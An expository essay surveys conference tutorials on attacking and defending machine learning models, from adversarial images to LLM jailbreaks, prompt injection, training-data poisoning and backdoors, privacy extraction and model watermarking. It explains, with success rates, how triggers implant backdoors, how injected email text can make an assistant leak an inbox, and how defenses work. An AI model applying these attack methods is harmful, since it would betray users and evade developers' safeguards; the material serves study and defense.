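# Conference Tutorials on Attacking and Defending Large Language Models

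## From image classifiers to language models: the background

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The companies behind them train the models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Attackers look for inputs that get around this training, and defenders try to stop them. Since 2023, the main conferences in machine learning and in natural language processing (NLP, the part of computer science that deals with human language) have run half-day tutorials on both attacks and defenses.

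Work on deceiving classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, predates large language models and goes back at least to 2004. It grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that accurate image classifiers could fail on pictures with changes too small for a person to see. Over the next few years, researchers settled on a vocabulary and a standard mathematical problem, learned some rules about testing from a long run of broken defenses, and taught this material in conference tutorials. The people who now teach attacks on language models inherited it, and it isn't obvious in advance how much of it still applies.

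### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. The result looks like the same photograph to a person, but GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, labelled it a gibbon. Surveys such as *Adversarial Examples* (2017) show the clean image, the noise and the altered image in three panels. Ten years after the original paper, Fu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) still used the example at the start of their tutorial about chatbots, *Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks*.

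The noise in the panda image is far from random. A classifier has a loss, a number that is large when its answer is wrong, and calculus gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel value so that the loss rises. That set of directions is the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the same tiny amount in its harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's internal parameters, J the loss, ∇ₓ J the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ε the size of the nudge and η the resulting noise. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

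Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes to an input can fool a neural network because such networks behave more like linear models than people had assumed. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If there are n values and the weights have an average magnitude of m, changing every value by ε in the worst direction shifts the total by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each change stays invisible. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values, so with an average weight of 0.01, changes of 0.007 add up to a shift of more than 10. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the same one-step method with a larger ε of 0.25 drove the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9 percent. They also stressed that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another with a different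 design and different training data, which is odd and matters a good deal to attackers.

"Small" and "fools" need exact meanings before anyone can test a defense. Researchers usually define them with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) covers each of these and remains a good introduction to them.

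An attacker may accept any wrong label or want a particular one. A malware writer, for example, wants the detector to label a malicious program as harmless, and gains nothing if it labels a harmless program as malicious.

Most of the image research limits how much an attacker can change the image. If x is the original and x′ the altered version, some measure of the distance between them, usually a norm, must be at most a fixed ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many values changed. A change within such a limit is called a norm-bounded perturbation. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is "highly limited" and does not match real attackers well. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails even here will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. That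 seems right, but passing the test is little evidence that a model would withstand the freer attacker.

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds two categories, gray-box for partial knowledge and no-box for an attacker who cannot even query the model. White-box testing became the norm for images because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement of a defense. It also follows a security tradition, Kerckhoffs' principle of 1883, which holds that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works, as long as a small replaceable secret, such as an encryption key, stays hidden. A defense that survives white-box attack should also survive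 black-box attack, but the reverse does not follow.

Most of the paper's advice amounts to asking whoever proposes a defense to try hard to break it. This requires adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense they face. Running last year's attack programs with their default settings is not enough, because their makers tuned them against last year's defenses. Gradient masking is the standard example of how a weak defense can look strong. The defense scrambles the model's gradients, so attacks that follow gradients fail, but the adversarial examples still exist and an attacker can find them by querying the model or switching to a different loss. Random testing is also inadequate. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure, whereas an adversary searches for one deliberately.

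### Kolter and Mądry's 2018 tutorial

The main tutorial of the image period is *Adversarial Robustness: Theory and Practice*, which Mądry and Kolter gave in 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. It opened with the steep fall in error rates on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. It then showed an image of a pig that a classifier labelled "pig" with 91 percent confidence. After noise scaled by 0.005 was added to the image, the classifier labelled it "airliner" with 99 percent confidence.

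In the introduction, Mądry and Kolter gave security, safety and "ML alignment" as reasons to worry about brittle models, and described threats from training through deployment. Someone can poison the training data or, worse, use it to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a chosen trigger later switches on. Once a company offers the model as a web service, outsiders can copy it by querying it, or build adversarial examples from its answers alone. Mądry and Kolter's slide gives the answer "In short: No" to the question of whether limited access provides security.

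Kolter then taught two parts, on adversarial examples and verification and on training robust models, and Mądry finished with a part called "Adversarial Robustness Beyond Security". The online notes that go with the talk have a more mathematical order. As the index *Adversarial Robustness Tutorial Link* lists them, the chapters are an introduction, linear models, adversarial examples ("solving the inner maximization") and adversarial training ("solving the outer minimization"). Zhang (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, kept the same four headings for a talk of his own. The last two chapter titles refer to the two halves of one formula, which organizes the whole course:

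min over θ of E₍x,y₎∼D [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out. As before, x is an image, stored as a list of numbers, and y is its correct label. The perturbation δ is another list of the same length, which the attacker adds to x. ‖δ‖ is the size of δ under the chosen norm, and ε is the limit on that size. L is the loss of a model with parameters θ on the input x + δ when the correct label is y. The inner "max" finds the allowed δ that makes this loss largest for a given image. E₍x,y₎∼D is an average over pairs of images and labels drawn from the data distribution D. The outer "min" searches for the parameters θ that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. Ordinary training is the same problem with δ fixed at zero.

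The formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who took it from robust optimization, a field with roots in Abraham Wald's statistics. Its appeal is that it combines attack and defense in one problem, where attacking a network means solving the inner maximization and defending it means solving the outer minimization. It also defines success, since a loss close to zero would mean that no permitted change fools the model. All of this depends on which changes δ are permitted. In their tutorial, Mądry and Kolter list changes with small norms, rotations and shifts, and changes to a network's internal features. They call the choice an important question but put it aside, saying only that any robust model has to cope with small norm-bounded changes.

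Exact methods for the inner half work only on small or moderate-sized networks, and the outer half is harder still, so practitioners use approximations. The standard one for the inner half is projected gradient descent. It repeats the panda step several times at a smaller size, and if the image moves too far from the original, it returns the image to the nearest permitted point. (It is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.) Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that rare, isolated, worse points may exist.

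Adversarial training approximates the outer half by training the model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. The attacks have to be regenerated throughout training because the model keeps changing. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used the one-step attack in this way and cut a network's error rate on such inputs from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. With the stronger multi-step attack, Mądry and colleagues reached 89 percent accuracy on MNIST under the strongest white-box attacks in their tests, and 46 percent on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Against weaker black-box attacks, accuracy was 95 and 64 percent. Their paper concludes that secure neural networks are "within reach", which was fair for handwritten digits, but the best CIFAR10 network still misclassified more than half of the images under the strongest attacks.

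An accuracy of this kind holds only against the attacks that somebody tried. The abstract on NeurIPS's *Adversarial Robustness* page instead emphasizes verification, which means proving that no permitted change alters the model's answer. *L4.2 Adversarial Robustness* (Gu, 2021), course slides modelled on the tutorial, divides this part into finding adversarial examples by local search, attacks with physical objects, exact verification by combinatorial search, and verification by convex relaxation, which replaces the hard problem with an easier one whose answer errs on the safe side. By early 2019, nobody had made exact methods work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

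That paper appeared shortly after the tutorial and gave the field a guarantee that does scale. Randomized smoothing wraps an ordinary classifier in a vote. Instead of classifying an image once, it classifies many copies, each with different random noise, and takes the majority answer. The noise is much larger than the attacker's perturbation and drowns it out. If the most common answer has probability p_A, the runner-up has probability p_B and the noise has standard deviation σ, the majority answer provably stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

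R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.5, a top answer on 90 percent of the copies and a runner-up on 10 percent, R comes to about 0.64.

In practice one has to estimate the two probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds with very high probability but not certainty. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37 percent at 1.0 and 12 percent at 3.0. This protection is modest, since a radius of 1.0 is enough to change a single pixel from black to white or to shift a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255. It also reduces accuracy on clean images, which fell from 67 percent for the model with the smallest radius to 44 percent for the one with the largest.

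In his closing part, Mądry discussed the drawbacks of robustness. Robust models are harder to train and need to be larger. They can also need far more data. Mądry and Kolter present a theorem about an artificial problem in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with the dimension of the input. Another theorem shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, because ordinary training benefits from many weak clues that an attacker can flip, and robust training must avoid relying on them. One benefit of robust models is that their gradients pick out parts of a picture that make sense to a human viewer.

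University lecturers kept using the material for years. A spring 2024 course at the University of Pennsylvania credits the tutorial for its lecture on adversarial examples. The course then covers adversarial training and randomized smoothing, followed by a guest lecture on language models.

Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research also taught tutorials in these years, including a practical one at CVPR, the main computer vision conference. In *Our tutorial on Practical Adversarial Robustness at CVPR* (2021), Chen's co-presenter promises to show how to use attacks and how to mitigate them, with working code in standard libraries such as TensorFlow and Foolbox. Chen and colleagues taught again at NeurIPS on December 5, 2022, less than a week after the release of ChatGPT. This tutorial was on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers first train on unlabelled data and then adapt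 to particular tasks. The outline starts with the basics of such models and of robustness, moves on to computer vision and then to models for computer code, and ends with a live coding demonstration and a panel discussion. It is organized by kind of model, whereas Kolter and Mądry organized their tutorial around the two halves of a formula. Privacy was now a stated concern alongside robustness.

### From pixels to words

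Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, such as 0.007, the way images can. An attacker has to preserve a sentence's meaning, which no norm measures and which a single swapped word can reverse. Singh (2019), in a tutorial at the North American NLP conference, NAACL, showed this by replacing "like" in the sentence "I like this movie". Choosing a random word gives "lamp". Choosing a word of the same part of speech gives "eat", which is grammatical but absurd. Using a language model to choose a word that fits gives "hate", which reads naturally but means the opposite, so a classifier that changes its verdict has not made a mistake.

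Chang, He and colleagues (2021) worked within this limit in *Robustness and Adversarial Examples in Natural Language Processing*, an EMNLP 2021 tutorial with Singh among its four presenters. They covered attacks that replaced words with synonyms, paraphrased sentences or altered characters to fool systems for sentiment analysis, question answering and translation. Another attack misled the best reading comprehension systems of the day by adding a distracting sentence to a passage without changing the right answer. On defense, they taught training on attacked text and certified robustness. They explained that certificates are hard to get because an attacker can change several words independently, which makes the number of permitted variants of a sentence grow very quickly. Much of the rest did not involve an attacker, including parts on spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in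 one dataset and fail elsewhere, and on collecting better training data with people who try to trip up the model. Chang and colleagues treated adversarial examples largely as a debugging tool. One of their examples was an accidental error by Facebook's translation system, which turned an Arabic "good morning" into the Hebrew for "attack them". The man who had posted it was held by Israeli police for several hours. The last technical part was the closest to what came next. It covered systems that generate text, as well as adversarial triggers, which are short sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) that push a model toward a chosen output whatever input they accompany.

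### Models that refuse

A chatbot will talk about nearly anything, so a wrong label is no longer the main worry. Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training pushes the model toward the kind they preferred. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Fu and colleagues explain the word by calling safety training the "proverbial 'jail'" that the attacker wants to break.

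The attacker in the panda example had to start from a given photograph and stay close to it, whereas someone writing a jailbreak can send any text of any length, as long as the model gives the forbidden answer. People found many jailbreaks by trying prompts until one worked. Automated adversarial prompting uses an algorithm to search for them instead. The algorithm may follow gradients, breed and select candidate prompts in an evolutionary search, or have a second language model write them. Gradient search requires white-box access to some model, not necessarily the target, while the other two methods need only black-box access.

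Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, but it is a different problem. It consists of instructions hidden in material a model reads, which the model then follows against its user's or developer's wishes. For example, a stranger might send an email to someone whose assistant summarizes their messages, and include a line telling the assistant to pass on the contents of the inbox. If the assistant complies, the user is the victim, whereas in a typical jailbreak the user is the attacker. The injected request may also be harmless in itself, since assistants normally forward email, so training a model to refuse harmful requests isn't enough to solve the problem. Fu and colleagues give a related example from hiring, in which a weak applicant adds adversarial text to a résumé and the model that screens it changes its verdict from rejection to "Hire."

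Red-teaming is testing a model by trying to make it fail, by hand or automatically. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. A red team may use the same jailbreaks as an attacker, but it works for the defense, usually before the model is released. Its findings may lead to more safety training or to a guardrail, a component around or inside a language model that checks or steers its inputs and outputs. A simple guardrail is a second, smaller model that checks each request and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Both remedies can cause over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process on a computer.

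The results of this testing are usually quoted as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the unwanted output. This rate is less objective than the error rate of an image classifier, whose labels are either right or wrong, because someone has to decide whether a chatbot's answer was really harmful, and that judge, human or machine, may be strict or lenient. The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a paper could report either figure for the same attack.

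Attack success rates depend on the threat model, as they always have. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, states that these rates mean something only under a defined threat model, and that one cannot compare them directly across threat models or attackers' aims. The same model may have a 90 percent rate for an attacker who can read its weights and a 30 percent rate for one who can only type into a chat window. This matters in tutorials, which put figures from many papers side by side on a slide.

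### What a conference tutorial is

Most of the time at a research conference goes to short talks on new papers. A tutorial is a longer class, often held the day before the main program, in which a few researchers teach a subject to colleagues who don't work on it. The presenters generally provide slides, a reading list and a short abstract in the proceedings. Chang and colleagues required only basic knowledge of calculus, machine learning and NLP for their tutorial. They expected about 60 percent of the content to come from other people's research, which leaves a large share for their own. That is normal and mostly useful, since presenters know their own results best, but it makes a tutorial partly a survey and partly a presentation of their own work.

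Three of the relevant conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, belong to the Association for Computational Linguistics and choose their tutorials together. ACL's *Tutorial Abstracts* (2025) describes the procedure. The conferences issue a joint call for proposals, two to three reviewers assess each one, and the tutorial chairs of all three conferences then meet to make the final choice and assign each tutorial to a venue. For 2025 they received 76 proposals and placed eight at ACL. That is about one in ten, but the overall acceptance rate was higher because NAACL and EMNLP drew on the same pool. The eight tutorials ran in slots of three and a half hours, four at once in the morning and four in the afternoon, so one person could attend at most two in full.

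Under ACL's public criteria, reviewers look at clarity and preparedness, the novelty and timeliness of the topic, the instructors' experience, likely audience interest, a commitment to open teaching materials, diversity (of languages as well as people) and fit with the requested venue. These criteria favor new subjects with well-known teachers, and attacks on language models have been such a subject since 2023. The criteria don't include checking the results that a tutorial will repeat, so each result depends on whatever review its own paper went through. These papers are often very recent. In August 2024, Fu and colleagues told their audience that most of the work they were about to cover dated from 2023 and 2024.

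## NAACL 2024: security and privacy across a model's life

*Combating Security and Privacy Issues in the Era of Large Language Models* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) was a half-day tutorial at the NAACL conference in Mexico City in June 2024. It covered security threats to a language model from the collection of its training data to the theft of the finished model. It started with attacks on training, moved on to attacks on a model in use, including jailbreaks, and then took up privacy, copyright and future research.

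### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning means slipping altered examples into a model's training data. Some attackers only want to make the model worse, but the tutorial focuses more on those who plant backdoors.

Muhao Chen of the University of California, Davis, who taught this part, also defines the attack formally in a separate talk on the same material. Chen, in *On the Mitigation of Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, starts from a training set of inputs and outputs. The attacker alters a small share of them so that each altered input contains a trigger t and each altered output is the one the attacker wants, z. Because t is rare in ordinary text, the model sees it almost only next to z, and it learns that

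P(z | t) ≫ E[P(Y | X)]

In words, the trigger predicts the attacker's output much more strongly than an ordinary input X predicts its output Y. Suppose a meaningless two-letter token appears in a few dozen film reviews, all labelled positive. A classifier trained on them may then label any review containing that token positive, even if the rest of the review is harsh. Neural networks learn simple patterns like this easily. Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem, because the token almost never appears in normal use and accuracy on clean inputs barely changes. According to Chen, poisoning less than 1 percent of the data usually gives an attack success rate above 90 percent. Subtler triggers, such as a sentence structure or a writing style, typically require poisoning 1 to 10 percent.

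The attacker behind the panda image needed a finished model, but someone planting a backdoor acts before the model exists and needs access to its training data. That access can be cheap. The opening slides of *Combating Security and Privacy Issues in the Era of LLMs* (Chen, 2024) cite research on web-scale datasets in which $60 was enough to poison just under 0.01 percent of a corpus, with a backdoor that worked more than 60 percent of the time.

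Xu and He (2023), in *Security Challenges in Natural Language Processing Models*, a tutorial at EMNLP six months earlier, describe an attack on machine translation that used 32 poisoned sentence pairs among 200,000. It was meant to make a system translate the German word for "immigrants" as "illegal immigrants". In another experiment, the attackers attached an insult to Van Gogh's name 91.8 percent of the time, but the same method inserted "flat" before "earth" only 2.6 percent of the time. A stealthier version raised the second figure to 40.1 percent. I suspect "earth" is so common that clean examples outweigh the poisoned ones. In any case, a single success rate for poisoning hides a lot of variation between targets.

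Language models add two more stages that an attacker can poison. One is instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on instructions paired with good responses. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both often depend on many outside workers, any of whom could be malicious.

Chen reports a study by Jiashu Xu and colleagues that poisoned only the instructions, not the examples. One instruction can apply to many examples, so the attackers needed only about 1,000 tokens in a set of more than 150,000. On a hate speech task, their best instruction attack succeeded 94.5 percent of the time, while four attacks that altered the examples succeeded 36 to 65 percent of the time. Accuracy on clean inputs was about 92 percent under all of these attacks. Larger models were more vulnerable, presumably because they follow instructions better. The backdoor also carried over to other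 tasks, and further training did not reliably remove it.

A trigger can even be a topic of conversation. Chen describes a model trained to be subtly negative whenever a user asks about a particular politician, and normal otherwise. A filter for strange tokens would miss this trigger. Chen also cites an experiment that attacked human feedback by reversing 5 percent of the preference judgments. In more than 73 percent of cases, the resulting model's answers were over 30 percent longer, which wastes computing power. In a harmful version of the attack, the rate of harmful output rose more than sevenfold.

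### Where the defenses go

Chen and colleagues place defenses against poisoning at three points: when developers prepare the data, while they train the model, and when people use it.

During data preparation, the defender tries to find the poisoned examples and throw them out. Xu and He teach several ways to do this, including a simple statistical test for words that go with one label suspiciously often:

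z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples that contain the word, p is the share of those examples with a given label, and p₀ is that label's share of the whole dataset. If half of all reviews are positive and a word appears in 50 reviews, all of them positive, z is about 7, far more than chance would produce. An ordinary word such as "wonderful" may also score highly, so using the test to filter data can remove good examples along with bad ones. Xu and He extend the test from words to grammatical structures to catch triggers that are sentence patterns.

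When a possibly compromised model is in use, the defender looks for triggers in its inputs. ONION, a method that both tutorials teach, deletes each word of an input in turn and uses a separate language model to measure how much more natural the sentence becomes. It then removes any word whose deletion makes the sentence much more natural. This works on a stray token but not on a trigger made of fluent text. RAP changes the input slightly and measures the model's confidence, which shifts on a clean input but hardly shifts when a trigger is controlling the answer. Chen rates both methods as weak against triggers hidden in style or syntax and calls detecting such triggers an unresolved challenge.

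Defenses during training can avoid detection altogether. Nested PoE, which Chen developed with Victoria Graf and Qin Liu, builds on a technique called product of experts. Two models train together on the poisoned data, a main model and a much smaller one, and the loss depends on their combined answer:

P(answer) = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p is the main model's probability for each possible answer, and b is the small model's. In effect, the formula multiplies the two, and softmax rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The small model has too little capacity to learn much beyond shortcuts, so it learns the trigger. Once it confidently predicts the attacker's label on a poisoned example, the combined answer already matches the training data, so training does little to teach the main model the trigger. After training, the defender discards the small model. The nested version uses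 several small models so that they can learn different kinds of trigger.

Graf and colleagues tested this on OffensEval, a dataset for recognizing offensive language. They poisoned 20 percent of the training data with a mixture of triggers based on words, sentences, syntax and style.

| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 90.8% |
| TERM | 95.3% |
| CUBE | 69.0% |
| Product of experts, one small model | 51.1% |
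| Nested PoE | 29.1% |

Accuracy on clean inputs generally stayed above 80 percent. The defense did much better than the alternatives, one of which was worse than no defense at all, but the attack still worked more than a quarter of the time, which would worry anyone running a real service. I am less sure what the result implies about realistic poisoning. Chen notes that laboratory tests use arbitrary rates such as 1 or 5 percent, whereas 0.01 percent is practical on web-scale data. The rate in this experiment was 2,000 times higher than that. A small model may not learn a trigger that appears in one of ten thousand examples, and the experiment didn't test whether the main model would then learn it.

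The task also matters. In OffensEval, the model assigns a label, while an attacker may want a chatbot to stop refusing requests whenever the trigger appears. *Backdoors on LLMs*, a 2025 presentation of the BackdoorLLM benchmark, reports tests of defenses on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small open chatbot from Meta, and concludes that existing defenses are not effective against these jailbreaking backdoors. The 2024 figures make defenses look more effective than this because their successes came mostly from classifiers.

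### Attacks on a model in use

Customers of a web service usually can't inspect or retrain the model behind it, so their own defenses have to work on inputs and outputs. Chen and colleagues list five threats at this stage: prompt injection, malicious task instructions, jailbreaks, adversarial demonstrations and training-free backdoors. An adversarial demonstration is a misleading worked example placed in the prompt for the model to learn from. A training-free backdoor plants a trigger without retraining the model.

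They also name four kinds of defense. Prompt robustness estimation checks how stable the model's behavior is when the prompt changes. A demonstration-based defense puts correct worked examples before the user's input to steer the model back to correct behavior. Role-playing prompts give the model a role that makes it less likely to go along with an attack. Ensemble debiasing combines models to cancel out a bias in one of them, much as product of experts does. The first three take little compute and need no access to the weights, but they rely on the suspect model responding sensibly to a better prompt.

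The class itself had a narrower scope. *Test-time Threats to LLMs* (Xiao, 2024) has only two headings, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and more than half of its slides cover jailbreaks. Much of the jailbreak material concerns automated adversarial prompting, which the ACL tutorial covered in more detail two months later.

Xiao also covers a jailbreak that changes the model instead of the prompt. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own data. A modest number of harmful examples can undo the safety training, and even harmless ones can weaken it. Xiao calls the obvious remedy of mixing in some examples of harmful requests with safe answers ineffective.

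Xiao's group proposes BackdoorAlign, which uses a backdoor for a good purpose. During fine-tuning, the company puts a secret prompt in front of the safety examples so the model learns to associate the prompt with refusing harmful requests. It then adds the same prompt to every conversation. In one example, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 refused a dangerous request with the secret prompt and answered it without. I like this idea because it uses the main strength of a backdoor, a strong association learned from very few examples. But it only helps when the company controls both fine-tuning and deployment, since someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the secret prompt out.

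Xiao groups defenses against prompt injection by whether they act on training, inference or the surrounding system. Developers can train a model on examples of injections, but this is expensive, covers only the attacks they thought of and reduces performance on normal tasks.

The discussion of inference is the most instructive part of the handout because Xiao shows how each simple defense fails before offering a better one. Suppose a user asks about the weather in New York, and the web page the assistant reads also contains an instruction to promote a gift card scam. A developer could mark the page's text as data and tell the model to ignore any instructions in it, but an adaptive attacker can imitate the marker so that the planted instruction appears to come from the user. Secret markers prevent this imitation, but the model may still obey the instruction because it learned to follow instructions.

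Xiao's group therefore stopped asking the model to ignore the injection. Their method, FATH, tells the model to answer every instruction but put its answer to the user's request inside secret tags. An ordinary program then passes on the weather report and discards the gift card message. Xiao reports that FATH outperforms several existing defenses that need only black-box access. The model still has to decide which instruction came from the user, though, and an attacker could target that decision.

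In the last approach, a language model plans each step of a task, such as reading a file or sending an email, but a separate program checks the step against fixed security rules before carrying it out. Text on a web page cannot change these rules. However, someone has to write good rules first, and the program will still carry out any harmful step the rules permit.

### Privacy

The privacy part covers what a model reveals about its training data. Sun (2024), in *Handling Privacy Risks of LLMs*, distinguishes two attacks. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's note, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. One method compares how well the model predicts the text with how well it predicts slightly altered versions. In training-data extraction, the attacker recovers training text by querying the model. Sun considers extraction more severe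 because the attacker doesn't need the record beforehand. Membership inference can also help with extraction by identifying which of the model's outputs are likely to be memorized.

Sun gives two main examples of extracting training data from real models. Researchers collected 1,800 candidate passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed that more than 600 were word-for-word training text, some of it personal information. A later team spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered over 10,000 distinct training passages.

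Deleting names from the data is not enough, since people can often work out who a record describes from other sources. Researchers have done this with Netflix film ratings, and with hospital records matched to newspaper stories. A stronger option is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let M be the training procedure, D a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one record removed or added. Then for any set S of possible results,

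Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Developers usually achieve the guarantee by capping each example's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

Sun's best illustration is a study that fine-tuned GPT-2 models on customer reviews with and without differential privacy (ε = 4), used them to generate artificial reviews, and trained classifiers on those reviews. The score for predicting a review's rating was 0.733 with the original data, 0.709 with artificial reviews from the largest model without differential privacy, and 0.694 with it. Most of the loss therefore came from using artificial reviews rather than from adding differential privacy. The researchers also planted five fake secrets in the training data. Four appeared in the artificial reviews without differential privacy, and none appeared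 with it. The formal guarantee is much weaker than that result suggests. With ε = 4, e^ε is about 55, so even when δ is negligible, a result with a 1 percent chance in one case could have a 55 percent chance in the other.

Text is also hard to protect because the same secret may appear in many records, and hiding the influence of one record doesn't hide the others. Sun ends with an argument from Hannah Brown and colleagues that developers should train language models only on text that its writers explicitly meant for full public use. Few developers have done this. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) still describes internet-scale training sets that often contain sensitive personal information, and warns that fine-tuning on private data increases the risk of leaks.

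### Copyright and stolen models

The copyright part covers the problems of an author who wants to show that a company trained on a book without permission, and of a company that wants to show that a competitor copied its model. *Safeguarding LLM Copyright* (Li, 2024) leaves out the legal question of whether copyright protects a model's own output.

For the author's problem, Li presents DE-COP, a multiple-choice test in which a model must pick out an exact passage from a book among three paraphrases. A model that has trained on the book should do better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. On books that the closed models ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 might have trained on, the average score was 73 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best older method. For open models and GPT-3, the researchers measured how well the test separates such books from ones published too recently for training,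 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DE-COP averaged 0.921. Li correctly describes this as a 9.6 percent improvement over Min-K% Prob, a recent method, but a simpler method based on putting the text in lower case scored 0.900 in the same table and beat DE-COP on GPT-3. DE-COP's advantage on the closed models is much more convincing.

A company that sells access to a language model faces the threat of model extraction, in which a competitor trains a copy on the model's answers. Li's group defends against this with GINSEW, a watermark that hides a statistical pattern in the model's output. It splits the vocabulary into two secret groups and slightly raises or lowers their probabilities according to a sine wave. A copy trained on that output inherits the wave, so the owner can query a suspect model and look for a peak at the secret frequency.

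An alternative, CATER, swaps certain words for synonyms according to hidden rules. Chen and colleagues say that a thief can easily defeat it by swapping synonyms at random. Xuanli He and Qiongkai Xu, who taught the EMNLP tutorial, are among CATER's inventors.

### How new was it?

Chen and colleagues say in their proposal that no ACL-family tutorial had covered the topic well in the previous four years. They name a 2023 tutorial on privacy-preserving NLP as the closest and argue that theirs is broader, covering security as well as privacy and focusing on recent language models.

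The EMNLP tutorial is a much closer match. The ACL Anthology, the association's archive of papers, lists it as held in Singapore in December 2023, well within the four years. Xu and He divided it into sessions on backdoors, model extraction and privacy leakage, three of the main subjects that Chen and colleagues taught the following June. The backdoor slides share several papers with Chen's talk and already include the poisoning of instruction tuning.

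Chen and colleagues may have written their claim to be first before the Singapore tutorial took place, since they discuss a March 2024 conference as a possible venue. But the published version cites a paper from April 2024, so they had time to correct it. They also describe their subject as "indirectly supervised NLP", the topic of an earlier tutorial by Muhao Chen, which suggests that they reused old text. The claim is still wrong, but they did add jailbreaks, prompt injection and the poisoning of human feedback to what Xu and He had outlined.

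In their abstract, Chen and colleagues ask how to make policies against the misuse of generated text, but neither the outline nor the opening slides address this question. The planned closing part covers protecting confidential data when customers adapt a model on a company's servers, defenses whose decisions can be explained, private information that a model has already learned, and better documentation of risks. The organizers of a research seminar held in November 2025 write in their report, *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, that researchers still do not understand the field well because companies deployed the models before anyone had time to study the risks.

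Chen and colleagues expected around 300 people and estimated that at least 60 percent of the work covered would come from other researchers. That estimate may be accurate for the tutorial as a whole, but much of the detailed explanation covers the presenters' own methods, including BackdoorAlign, FATH and GINSEW. Li's reference list has six papers, including three that Li wrote or co-wrote.

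## ACL 2024: jailbreaks as adversarial examples

In August 2024, two months after the Mexico City tutorial, a group from the University of California, Riverside taught *Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks* at the ACL conference in Bangkok. It was one of six tutorials that ACL (2024) chose from 27 submissions. Chen and colleagues had covered threats ranging from a language model's training data to theft of the model, whereas Fu and colleagues concentrated on the inputs that people send to a finished model, especially jailbreaks. Six of the eight contributors were doctoral students, some in NLP and some in computer security.

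Most of the presenters had already written a survey of the field, *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023). It reviews research mainly from 2023 and often gives the argument where a slide has only a diagram.

### The panda and the jailbreak

Fu and colleagues open by defining adversarial attacks as inputs that look normal to people but make a neural network misbehave. They show the panda image and remark that this seems to be a fundamental weakness that a decade of research has not fixed. A few slides later, a model refuses a harmful request but answers it when a string of apparent gibberish is attached. Fu and colleagues present the two cases as the same weakness.

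The comparison fits this kind of jailbreak well because in both cases an algorithm uses the model's own gradients to compute a change that would mean nothing to a person but reverses the model's behavior. However, a garbled string doesn't look normal to anyone, so the jailbreak on the slide doesn't meet the tutorial's own definition of an adversarial example.

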